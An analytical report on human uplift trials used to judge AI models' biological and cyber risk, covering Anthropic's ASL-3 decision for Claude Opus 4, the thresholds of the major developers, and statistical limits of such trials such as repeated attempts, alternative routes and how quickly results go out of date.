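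In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that includes classifiers to block dangerous biological and chemical conversations. Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, described the release as the first real test of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's abilities. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of mass harm and use it.

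Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but close enough that Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. A developer that looked only at the average could have called the model safe. Anthropic released Sonnet 4, with an uplift of 1.70, under ASL-2.

Uncertainty in the scores supports this distinction. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and from 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, so only Sonnet 4's upper bound is below 2.8. If the ± figures are standard errors, neither upper bound is below 2.8, and Anthropic would have had to rely on other evidence to clear Sonnet 4. Anthropic had also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

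The trial was only part of the evidence. Deloitte's specialists spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 had also improved on automated tests of biological knowledge and of multi-step tasks. Anthropic called its decision precautionary, meaning that it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that it was.

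Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision. They did not think the existing evaluations were strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, partly because the tests left out physical skill and access to equipment. But the evaluations made the danger plausible, and they thought that was enough to justify precautions. They also noted that readers mostly have to take the published results on trust.

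### What developers' rules ask for now

Anterola and colleagues compared the three largest developers' biological thresholds in July 2026. All three developers refer to uplift, but none specifies an uplift trial or a number that would determine whether a threshold has been crossed.

| Developer | Lower biological threshold | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Treated as crossed since Claude Opus 4 |
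| OpenAI (April 2025) | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 treated as crossing it |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Uplift to low- or medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Gemini 3 Pro judged below it |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to describing risk, because expected harm depends on every step that leads to it. For the same reason, that wording is the hardest of the three to test with a trial. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 reached the threshold but applied the safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

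Anthropic's policy used to list in advance the evaluations that would show a model had crossed a threshold. It now calls for a "compelling argument" that a model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold, and that it would probably revise the wording. An argument can use more kinds of evidence than a single cut-off, but it also gives a developer more freedom to decide afterwards what the evidence means.

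In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, an earlier model, and therefore gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. This kind of comparison does not need a new human trial, as long as the company can tell which of two models is more dangerous.

Uplift trials still play a part in release decisions. Anthropic ran one with specialists for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But they have become less important at the lower threshold, which concerns help to novices. Once a developer treats every new model as able to help novices, another novice trial could change the decision only by showing that the safeguards are unnecessary, and that would take a large study with a low upper bound on uplift. The open question is now whether models can help with new kinds of weapon, and the relevant participants for studying that are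 specialists.

Developers other than Anthropic seem to have relied less on human trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial by only one of seven companies, Anthropic, but it apparently left out the 2024 studies by OpenAI and Meta. Ho and Berg estimated in June 2025 that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

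In cybersecurity, developers increasingly test what a model can do alone. Anterola and colleagues compare GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, without human participants, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. If a model can carry out an attack by itself, the number of attempts may depend more on computing power than on the number of would-be attackers, and uplift to a person becomes a poor measure of the danger.

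### Volunteers and determined attackers

Volunteers usually stop long before a determined attacker would, and the extra attempts can make the uplift larger or smaller than a trial measures. Suppose attempts are independent, and each succeeds 5% of the time without AI and 10% with it.

| Attempts per person | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
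| 20 | 64% | 88% | 24 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.997% | 0.6 points |

A trial that allowed one attempt would greatly understate the uplift for someone who could make 20. For someone who could make 100, AI would hardly change the chance of eventual success, though it would halve the average number of attempts needed. Real attempts cost money and risk discovery, so few attackers could make 100. Researchers can improve their estimate by recording the outcome of each attempt as well as each person's final result.

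Ho and Berg note that a laboratory trial may instead overstate uplift if the task is too simple, or if researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. For each trial, a developer has to judge whether the errors that overstate uplift are larger than those that understate it.

### Untested routes

A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on the others. Suppose an attacker can try two independent routes. The first works 10% of the time with or without AI, and the second works 5% of the time without AI and 20% with it. The chance that at least one works is

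without AI: 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

with AI: 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28%

A trial of the first route would correctly find no uplift, even though AI nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues use the same calculation for stages that an attacker can complete in several ways, and warn that treating such a stage as if it had only one route understates the risk.

Researchers can partly answer this objection by testing a step that every route has to include. If AI doesn't help anyone past that step and hardly anyone passes it unaided, the total risk stays low whichever route an attacker chooses. But researchers must again rely on judgement to decide whether an attacker could avoid the step.

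### How long a result lasts

Results from uplift trials go out of date quickly because both the models and their users improve. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, the estimated uplift was 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, released three months later. Part of that increase comes from comparing a larger model, since Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 1.70. Still, by May the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too low an estimate for Anthropic's best model.

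Findings of little or no uplift go out of date faster than findings of large uplift, because a newer model might help where an older one did not. If a model gave novices a lot of help in 2025, people can probably get at least as much help from the unprotected models of 2026. A developer that relies on a null result should therefore say in advance what would make it out of date, such as a new model that does clearly better on related tests.

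This would let developers apply one model's result to the next without a new trial, but it requires tests that can still distinguish between models. Ho and Berg found that by mid-2025 models already scored very high on most public biology question sets. Two models with nearly perfect scores may differ greatly in how much they help a person. A model can also become more dangerous as people learn to use it better, which no test of the model alone will detect.

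### Trials and release schedules

Human trials are also slow. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that laboratory studies like theirs can take months to plan and run. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that when reviewers ask for results on another model, researchers can't simply rerun the study as they would a benchmark, because they would have to recruit new people.

Short written trials fit a release schedule better, and Anthropic's two-day exercise produced results in time for a decision. But such trials leave out the physical work that sceptics consider the main obstacle. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. Developers could then use quicker tests to judge how far a new model differs from the last one tested in a laboratory. If they can't tell, they can apply the stricter safeguards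 provisionally, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, and remove them if a later trial justifies doing so.

Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using phased releases as natural experiments. Companies often give a new product to some customers before others, and researchers could compare the two groups during the gap at little extra cost. This could work well for programmers or office staff, whose output a company can record. It can't replace a misuse trial, because researchers can't ask customers to plan an attack, but it might show how quickly ordinary users learn to get more out of a new model.
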